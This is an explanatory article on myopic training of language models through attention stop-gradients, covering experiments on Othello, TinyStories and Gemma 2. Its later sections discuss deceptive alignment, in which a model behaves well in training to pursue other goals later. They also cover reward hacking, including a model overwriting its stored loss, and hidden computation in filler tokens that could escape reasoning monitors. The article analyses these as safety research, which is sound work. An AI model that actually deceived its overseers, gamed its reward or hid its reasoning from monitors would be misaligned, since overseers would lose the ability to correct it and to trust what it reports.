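$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle w, h_\theta\rangle - \langle w, h_{\theta^*}\rangle\big)^2 .$$

The three-way split of the gradient into direct, pre-cached and shared components also splits each change in the weights into three parts $\Delta_c$. The influence of a component is the amount by which its part reduces the mismatch, to a first approximation:

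$$I_c = -\langle \nabla_\theta R,\, \Delta_c \rangle .$$

Suppose the hidden state's value along $w$ is 1 and will end at 3, so the mismatch, half the squared difference, is 2. In the next step, the direct part raises the value by 0.3, the pre-cached part raises it by 0.2, and the shared part lowers it by 0.1. Their influences are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, which add up to 0.8. The mismatch falls by only 0.72, because the approximation ignores how the mismatch's slope changes during the step. Summing the influences over all steps gives each component's total contribution to the feature.

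Rofin and colleagues use Adam, a version of gradient descent that makes it harder to split a weight's update among the three gradient components. Adam divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Because of this division, the steps it would take for the three components separately don't add up to the step it takes for all of them together. On the first step, for example, Adam moves a weight by about $\eta$ whether its gradient is 1, 3 or 4. If a gradient of 4 consists of a direct component of 3 and a pre-cached component of 1, applying Adam to each separately would move the weight by a total of about $2\eta$, while applying it to their sum moves the weight by about $\eta$.

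The researchers therefore keep a separate running average $m_c$ for each component but divide all three by the same quantity, computed from the full gradient:

$$\Delta_c = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon} \cdot \frac{m_c}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}} .$$

Here $\hat v$ is the average of squared gradients, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, $\beta_1$ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and $t$ is the step number. In the example, the direct part is now $0.75\,\eta$ and the pre-cached part is $0.25\,\eta$, which add up to the real step.

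Influence assigns credit within one training run, but it doesn't show what would have happened without a component, as the toy case with the same target for both losses illustrates. Myopic training tests this but also changes the rest of the model, so the two methods are most useful together.

### Squares that don't matter yet

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an eight-by-eight board, and the position of the pieces determines which moves are legal. Rofin and colleagues trained their Othello model on about 5 million random games, written as lists of moves. They called an occupied square relevant if changing the colour of its piece would change which moves are legal next. The model doesn't need the other squares to predict the next move, but it may need them to predict moves a few turns later.

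Probes decoded the relevant squares better than the irrelevant ones in every layer, and the difference grew with depth. The influences also differed, and the table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for each component's total influence, measured on the 16 central squares at every fourth move.

| Component | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
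| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For irrelevant squares, the direct influence could be zero, while the pre-cached and shared influences were both positive. The model therefore learned to represent these squares from losses other than the one on the next move. Rofin and colleagues use this to explain why earlier researchers found the model's representation of the board unreliable, particularly for positions that allow the same next moves, since the features that distinguish such positions get a weaker training signal.

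Most of that signal comes from circuit sharing. At the midpoints of the intervals, the total for irrelevant squares is 7.2. The shared component contributes about 6.4 and the pre-cached component about 1.8, while the direct component is slightly negative. This makes sense for Othello, because a square irrelevant now will be relevant at another point in the game or in another game.

The intervals come from a single training run, so they don't include variation between runs. The researchers found that comparisons for individual squares and moves were noisy. The hidden states of their myopic model represented the board much less well. This is consistent with a role for pre-caching, but the model's unstable training could also have damaged its representation of the board.

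### Syntax and position in a story

Rofin and colleagues applied the same method to the small TinyStories model. They chose 21 features: ten parts of speech, ten grammatical relations such as subject and object, and a token's position in its story, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Counting tokens isn't enough to determine this position, because each 64-token training excerpt begins at a random place in a story.

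Losses on later tokens contributed little to syntactic features. The direct influence on parts of speech and grammatical relations was well above the pre-cached influence in all four layers. Probes for these features also worked about equally well in myopic and ordinary models. We would expect this, because detecting an adjective helps a model predict that a noun is likely to come next.

In the second and third layers, the pre-cached influence on the feature for position in the story was larger than the direct influence. The pre-cached influence began only after a fairly distinct transition during training, when the researchers suspect a circuit involving the feature formed. Knowing whether a story is beginning or ending probably does little to help predict the next word in most places, but it is relevant to many later words.

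These results don't explain the myopia gap on TinyStories. The grammatical features were nearly intact in the myopic models, and position in the story seems unlikely to account for such a large gap. The myopic models may have lacked features that nobody probed, such as which characters the story has mentioned and what they want. Or the choice of where the gradient was stopped may have kept later positions from learning to read features that were there.

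### Removing features from Gemma 2

Retraining a large model to measure influence would take too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues estimated something similar from the finished Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, which rewrites each hidden state at layer 15 as a combination of the few features that are active.

For each feature, they found texts that activate it strongly, removed it at the position $i$ where it was most active, and compared the model's predictions with and without it. Let $d_j$ be the change in the prediction at position $j$, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. Then

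$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i} d_j}{d_i} .$$

If removing a feature changes the immediate prediction by 0.04 nats and later predictions by a total of 0.08 nats, $Q$ is 2. The measurement covered roughly the next ten tokens. The researchers discarded features whose removal barely changed any prediction, which left 14,565.

Rofin and colleagues show that $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. The reasoning is that if removing a feature mainly hurts later predictions, the gradient that would restore it comes mainly from later losses.

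The derivation assumes that the change in each loss is proportional to its gradient, although removing a feature is a large change. The resulting errors cancel in the ratio if both losses are quadratic and lowest at the feature's trained value, but real losses may not meet these conditions. The derivation also assumes that the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the text, so that any change in them raises the expected loss by exactly the KL divergence. The shared component doesn't appear in $Q$.

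The features with the lowest values affect almost only the next prediction. One of them responds to the article "An" and has a $Q$ of 0.011, so removing it changes the next prediction about 90 times as much as all the measured later ones combined. The highest value, 13,711, belongs to a feature for class and method definitions in code, and most of the other features with the highest values also concern programming.

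Features related to code are also common among those with the lowest $Q$. The researchers used automatically written descriptions to class each feature by whether it related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure. These formal features had more extreme values of $Q$ in both directions, and the standard deviation of the logarithm of $Q$ was 1.63 for them and 1.23 for the rest. When the researchers strengthened individual features during text generation, those with high $Q$ led to more code and punctuation, while those with low $Q$ had no comparable effect.

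They take this as a sign that formal tasks such as parsing code need pre-caching. That may be true, but a high $Q$ can also result from a very small denominator. In code, the next token is often nearly certain, such as a bracket or colon that the language requires, so removing almost any feature leaves the immediate prediction unchanged. Because they average $Q$ over several texts, one such case can dominate the result. For example, nine texts with a ratio of 1 and one with a ratio of 10,000 average about 1,000. Predictable symbols could therefore produce some of the highest values even if code involved no more pre-caching than prose.

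### Whether look-ahead is mostly breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues originally proposed pre-caching and breadcrumbs as rival explanations of look-ahead. If pre-caching is the main source, features with high $Q$ should be especially useful for predicting tokens further ahead. Rofin and colleagues tested this by training linear maps from Gemma's hidden state at one position to tokens up to five places beyond the next, then measuring how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps rely on most.

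The correlation with $Q$ was negative at every distance, so features with mostly later effects aligned less closely with the look-ahead maps than features with mostly immediate effects. The researchers call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis and conclude that look-ahead comes from similarities between the features that different predictions need, not from implicit planning.

This is a reasonable reading for look-ahead over a few tokens, since it fits the small myopia gap in GPT-2 and the way fixed phrases work. But $Q$ describes only the region around the finished model. Later losses may have produced a feature early in training, before higher layers learned to use it for the immediate prediction, and that feature would still have a low $Q$. Features that came from circuit sharing can also have a low $Q$, so they can be mistaken for evidence of breadcrumbs.

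A feature can help a model predict a later token without revealing much about what that token is. In the Conditioned Majority task, the answer depends on the marks at earlier positions, but a single mark carries almost no information about the answer. The same is true of each sine in the sum-of-sines task. Such features are the clearest examples of pre-caching we have, but they would add little to the accuracy of a linear map trained to predict later tokens. A model can therefore do a great deal of pre-caching and still show a negative correlation, as long as it stores intermediate results.

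The maps also don't cover the cases that look most like planning. The rhyme words in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break, and the maps were trained on a general mixture of text, where couplets must be rare. Gemma 2 2B is also much smaller than Gemma-3-27B, the only model in which Ma and Rui found that the line break controls the rhyme. If later losses taught any of these models to store a rhyme in advance, this test would probably have missed it.

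## Whether myopia, and stop-gradients in particular, would make models safer

Alignment researchers became interested in myopic models before anyone had published a measurement of the myopia gap. They worried mainly about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Such a model gives something up now for a larger gain later, so a model that put no weight on later outcomes would seem to have no reason to deceive.

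Myopia also looked easier to define than deception. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) argues that nobody can define deception precisely enough to forbid it, and that overseers would often fail to notice it. For example, an AI that paints could plagiarise, and it could probably find a picture to copy more easily than an overseer could recognise the copy. The paper therefore proposes forbidding foresight in general, because deception that isn't obvious usually requires it. A system that always does what is best for the moment should rarely be capable of such deception.

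### Optimising through only some channels

The idea of myopia has been linked to stop-gradients from the start. Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, noted that Evan Hubinger was calling the idea "myopia" while another researcher was calling it "stop-gradients". Demski called it "directionality", because a predictor should change its beliefs to fit the world, not the other way around.

The stop-gradient in question comes from game theory. A player's strategy affects the payoff through the player's own moves, and also because other players know the strategy and adjust to it. Write $f(a, b)$ for the payoff from playing $a$ when the others expect $b$. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy $a^*$ with

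$$a^* \in \arg\max_{a} f(a, a^*),$$

so the player optimises the first argument and ignores the second. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver known for going straight more often than single-round reasoning recommends would win more often, but training on one round at a time doesn't reward that reputation. The definition of myopic weights that Wu and colleagues later gave has the same form, with the weights at earlier positions in place of the other players' expectations.

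Demski argued that supervised learning is myopic in this sense even if a network can tamper with its later training examples. Suppose a distorted answer raises the loss on one example by 0.1 nats but makes a later example 1 nat easier. Training on the first example weakens whatever produced the distortion, while training on the later one strengthens whatever exploits the easier example, which may be a different part of the network. Demski compares such parts to parasites because they benefit from the tampering without incurring the added loss. Tampering can survive if the same part happens to do both jobs, but that arrangement is fragile. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because it credits earlier actions for later results.

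Demski points out that this is not an argument against inner optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. In such a model, all the gradients may pass through one coherent structure, leaving parasites little to exploit. An inner optimiser could also give myopic answers throughout training while having less myopic values.

In the comments, Wei Dai objected that a model could cheat without looking beyond the present example. If its goal is a low number in the memory location that stores the loss, it might output a string that exploits a software flaw and overwrites that number. One reply was that training tends to produce simpler goals, much as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a wish to spread their DNA. Wei Dai answered that simpler goals would do less well on sufficiently varied data, so enough training might still favour the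 goal of lowering the stored number. Demski agreed that "myopic" and "changes only its beliefs" are different conditions, and that myopia may be the weaker one.

### A myopic objective and a myopic model

Much of the later debate was about whether a myopic training objective produces a model with myopic goals. There is a general reason to doubt that it does. Suppose a supervisor scores each action separately, and the agent learns to pick the action with the highest score without regard to later scores. For the agent to be competent, the score $M(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$ must reflect the action's long-run usefulness. To predict that score, the agent will probably have to work out where the action leads, so its reasoning won't be myopic even though its training is.

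The same behaviour can also be optimal under an ordinary reward. If the action leads to state $s'$, define

$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards. If the present score is 5, the best next score is 4 and $\gamma = 1$, the reward is 1. An agent that maximises long-run reward adds back the 4 it expects to earn afterwards and values the action at 5, exactly as the myopic agent does. With perfect optimisation, the two methods recommend the same actions.

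Defenders of myopic training accept this but argue that the methods fail differently. A small mistake in a reward for outcomes can make a drastic plan optimal, whereas a supervisor who approves actions one by one can reject any step that looks drastic. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points, and a person would not have approved those turns. Critics answer that a supervisor who notices such behaviour can also correct the reward. They add that people who don't know which actions are good have to judge them by their predicted outcomes, which brings back the original incentives. The defence then depends on an overseer more capable than the agent, such as a person assisted by other AI systems. The MONA experiments later supported both sides, because approval prevented multi-step reward hacking but stopped doing so when the researchers based approval on outcomes.

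Both sides of this debate agree that myopic training doesn't reliably produce myopic goals. The length of training also doesn't limit how far ahead a model's goals reach. A training run that ends in July can't penalise a model for ignoring what happens in August, but the model may still acquire goals that extend beyond July.

### When a myopic agent still acts for later

Even if training produced a model that gives no weight to anything after the present step, the model might still be deceptive, as Xu and Hubinger (2021) show in *Open Problems with Myopia*. They call this disregard for later steps time-limited myopia, distinguish it from myopic training, and say that nobody yet knows exactly what myopic thinking consists of.

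Their test is a button that gives an agent a reward of +1 when pressed and −10 in the next episode. An agent that doesn't press it gives up present reward for later reward, as a deceptive model would, so they want an agent that presses it. But an agent that counts only its present reward may still have reasons not to press it.

One reason is superrationality, which means choosing as if everyone who reasons the same way will make the same choice. If the agents in successive episodes think alike, either all of them press or none do. Each gets −9 if all press (+1 from its own press and −10 from its predecessor's) and 0 if none do. An agent could therefore conclude that refraining gains it 9 points in the present episode.

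Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. Suppose a press takes ten points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is at expects to gain one point by pressing and to lose ten points times the probability that it is one of the late agents, so it should refrain if that probability is above 10 percent. A deceptive model might likewise be unsure whether it is in training or already deployed, and behave well in case it is in training.

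A third puzzle has two buttons. "STOP" gives the agent +1 and ends the environment, while "DEFERENCE" gives it -1 and gives the previous agent +10. The agent might have a reason to defer even though it seems to exist already, because it might be a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist. Deferring would then raise its chances of existing. Xu and Hubinger worry that a deployed model could defer to the values of its past versions for similar reasons.

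Training partly counteracts such reasoning. An agent that refrains from pressing the button loses a point immediately, so training on immediate reward will push it towards pressing. But this pressure ends when training does, and it doesn't affect reasoning that never lowers the immediate reward, such as that of a deceptive model that behaves perfectly in training.

Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", a decision rule that would make an agent ignore all such considerations. The agent would, for instance, always defect against copies of itself and never wonder which time step it was at. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what the action causes, meets several of the requirements. But an agent using it would have reason to replace it with a rule that does better in these puzzles. One commenter thought that building a reliably "dumb" agent might be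 about as hard as aligning one. Making the agent certain of its situation wouldn't be enough, because it could be certain that it was in a simulation.

The last problem Xu and Hubinger raise is that any sequence of actions is optimal for some myopic goal, so knowing that a model is myopic can never be enough to show that it is safe. An agent that myopically pursues the goal "do not press the button", for example, will never press it. A model might also have the myopic goal of doing well under gradient descent, and behave in training exactly as a deceptive model would. Xu and Hubinger consider this unlikely, because the goal is more complicated than most training objectives and they see no series of small improvements that would lead to it.

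### Ignoring effects on other decisions

*LCDT* offers a candidate for such a decision rule, called "lonely causal decision theory". Before choosing, an agent that uses it takes its diagram of what causes what and cuts the last link in every path from its present decision to any other decision, whether someone else's or its own later one. It then assumes that its choice can't change the probabilities of those other decisions. It can still predict other agents, and it can still consider distant effects of its choice that don't pass through another decision.

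One test problem in the proposal captures deceptive alignment. An agent can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. If it defects in training, it gets 1 point and the problem ends. If it cooperates, it goes on to deployment, where defecting gives 4 points and cooperating gives none. An agent that defects with probability $p$ each time expects

$$p + 4p(1-p)$$

points. This is highest at $p = 5/8$, where it is about 1.56, compared with 1 for always defecting. An agent that plans ahead will therefore sometimes cooperate in training in the hope of reaching deployment. (The proposal gives one third as the usual answer, but that figure belongs to a version of the puzzle with different payoffs.)

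The LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does in training affects the overseer, because the overseer is an agent. It is therefore indifferent to whether it defects in training, but it prefers to defect in deployment. It can't tell training from deployment, so it always defects. This is intended, because it lets developers see the bad incentive during training, when they can still address it.

The drawback is that an LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door. If a person's judgement determines its reward, every answer looks equally good to it. The suggested use is therefore to simulate other systems, especially HCH, a hypothetical setup in which a person answers questions with help from copies of that person, who have the same kind of help. The agent would only have to match HCH's output, which doesn't require influencing anyone.

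A commenter argued that the idea fails on its own terms, because almost any real action changes what other agents can do. Suppose an LCDT agent burns a kite that someone is flying. It has to assume that this doesn't affect the person's choices, including the choice to steer the kite left. It must therefore believe either that burning the kite does nothing, or that the kite is almost certainly gone and the person is probably still flying it. One reply accepted the inconsistency, arguing that it exists only while the agent is choosing, and that the agent could still learn from an accurate model of the world and simulate HCH. The commenter answered that such an agent might delete itself to free disk space, because it would expect its future self to produce the same output anyway.

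The method also depends on what the agent labels as an agent. If it models a person as a collection of parts, none of which counts as an agent, nothing prevents it from deceiving that person. An LCDT agent can also still make long-term plans. It might start building a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to continue the work. Another commenter noted that we could prevent this by making the agent assume it will do nothing after the present step, but then the agent couldn't think a problem through in several steps.

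The objection about labels seems the most serious in practice. A language model's weights contain no diagram with marked decisions, so it isn't obvious where to cut. Stop-gradients avoid this difficulty because a programmer can insert them without knowing what the model represents.

### What attention stop-gradients would change

The proposals all carry the name "myopia" or a close relative, but they remove different things:

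| Proposal | What it removes or ignores | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Demski's account of supervised learning | Credit for making later examples easier | Training signal |
| Time-limited myopia | Reward after the present step | Model's goals |
| LCDT | Effects on other decisions | Model's choice of action |
| Attention stop-gradients | Gradient from later losses to earlier hidden states | Training signal within one text |

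A deceptively aligned model behaves well so that training won't change its goals, or so that developers will deploy it. Deployment may be months away, whereas the off-diagonal gradient connects predictions within the same text. Ordinary pretraining has no gradient from what a model does after deployment to what it computes now, so stop-gradients have no such gradient to block. If a deceptive model predicts its training text accurately, its loss is low at every position, and myopic training puts no more pressure on it to change than ordinary training does.

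Stop-gradients could still help indirectly, by making models easier to interpret. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic transformers may have this advantage because everything the model computes at each position would serve its immediate prediction. Someone studying a feature at "thanks" would only have to work out how it helps predict "for", and could ignore the words after that.

But myopic training doesn't guarantee that every feature serves the next prediction, because it leaves circuit sharing in place. An interpreter who assumed it did would have misread the running count that myopic models with shared weights kept in the Majority task.

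Myopic training may also make some computations harder to follow. When a model stores an intermediate result at an earlier position, as the ordinary model did in the sine task, researchers can look for it there. Without pre-caching, a later position may have to compute the same result in fewer layers, mixed with its other computations.

There is a better case for using stop-gradients to limit hidden computation across positions. Some developers and researchers hope to monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out. That is less useful if a model can work out its answer at positions where the text is meaningless, as with filler tokens. In the multiplication experiment, extra zeros helped the ordinary model and hurt the myopic one, so Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models may be unable to use such positions.

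This benefit is also limited. The zeros in that experiment were easy to predict, and every multiplication problem had the same format. A model trained on more varied text might learn a computation at positions where it helps predict the next token. Because all positions share the same weights, the model might then do that computation at filler positions too, where later positions could read the result. A model can also still do a good deal of hidden computation within a single position, across dozens of layers.

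The interpretability claim is a hypothesis that Wu and colleagues leave to future work. They measured losses and benchmark scores, and probed models trained on the sine task. Rofin and colleagues probed myopic models for chosen features, which tests whether those features are readable but not whether people understand the model better. The Conjecture researchers reported only effects on performance. None of these studies measured deception, or whether a monitor could more easily detect bad behaviour in a myopic model. A fair test would compare ordinary and myopic models with similar losses, since a myopic model the same size as an ordinary one might deceive less only because it is less capable.

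### What stop-gradients leave in place

Removing pre-caching completely would leave other routes to long-term reasoning. When the next token depends on a plan, as with a chess move or the choice between "a" and "an", the loss on that token still rewards the model for working out the plan.

Stop-gradients also don't change whom the model imitates, so an accurate myopic predictor will still continue a patient fraudster's letter as the fraudster would. Myopia doesn't correct a model's mistakes about what people want, either. Xu and Hubinger's imitator might see a person buy paperclips, wrongly infer that people want as many as possible, and act accordingly.

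Later reinforcement learning can also add long-term aims, with or without stop-gradients in attention. If developers remove the stop-gradients at this stage to improve performance, the off-diagonal gradient returns and the model can learn to pre-cache. Keeping them would prevent this, but nobody can infer from pretraining experiments how much hidden computation would remain.

Attention stop-gradients seem to be a weak defence against deceptive alignment, because they keep training from rewarding preparation for later tokens in the same sequence, whereas deceptive alignment involves planning for what happens after training. They are more promising as a way to limit computation that a model spreads over many positions without writing it out, but this use is mostly untested.

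### Whether the cost is worth paying

Developers will find it hard to adopt a safety measure that makes their models much worse, since competitors who do without it will have better ones. Training with stop-gradients made GPT-2 only slightly worse, but in the Pythia models the drop in performance grew with size. This is a problem because the most capable models are the ones people most want to make safe.

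Developers could try to recover the lost performance by training a larger myopic model. This would take more compute, and the larger model could do more hidden computation at each position, which might cancel part of the safety benefit.

Another possibility is to let the model write its intermediate steps. In the multiplication experiment, the text went straight from the problem to the answer, so the model had to do any preparation without writing it down. If the training text also contained the partial products, each of their digits would be a token to predict, and the loss on that digit would directly train the computation that produces it. A myopic model might then learn problems that it can't solve without written steps, and people could read more of its work. Neither the capability gain nor the safety gain is certain, however, and the written steps may not reflect everything that determines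 the model's answer.

Wu and colleagues also propose using myopia more selectively. A system would normally run an ordinary model, but switch to a locally myopic one for tokens where immediate accuracy matters more than preparing for later tokens. These might be especially important tokens, or tokens near the end of the text, where there is little left to prepare for. They do not specify how the system would identify such tokens.

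For a model like GPT-2, the average gain would be small, about 2 percent more probability for the correct token. The gain could be larger on selected tokens, but swapping requires both models. Unless the swapped token is the last one, the system also has to run the ordinary model at that position to produce the hidden states that later positions were trained to use.

This proposal is mainly a way to improve accuracy. It wouldn't remove hidden preparation, because the local myopic model relies on whatever the ordinary model has already stored. Comparing the two models might be more useful for safety than swapping them. If the local myopic model predicts certain tokens much better, the ordinary model may be using its capacity at those positions for something other than predicting the next token, and researchers would have a reason to look at them more closely.
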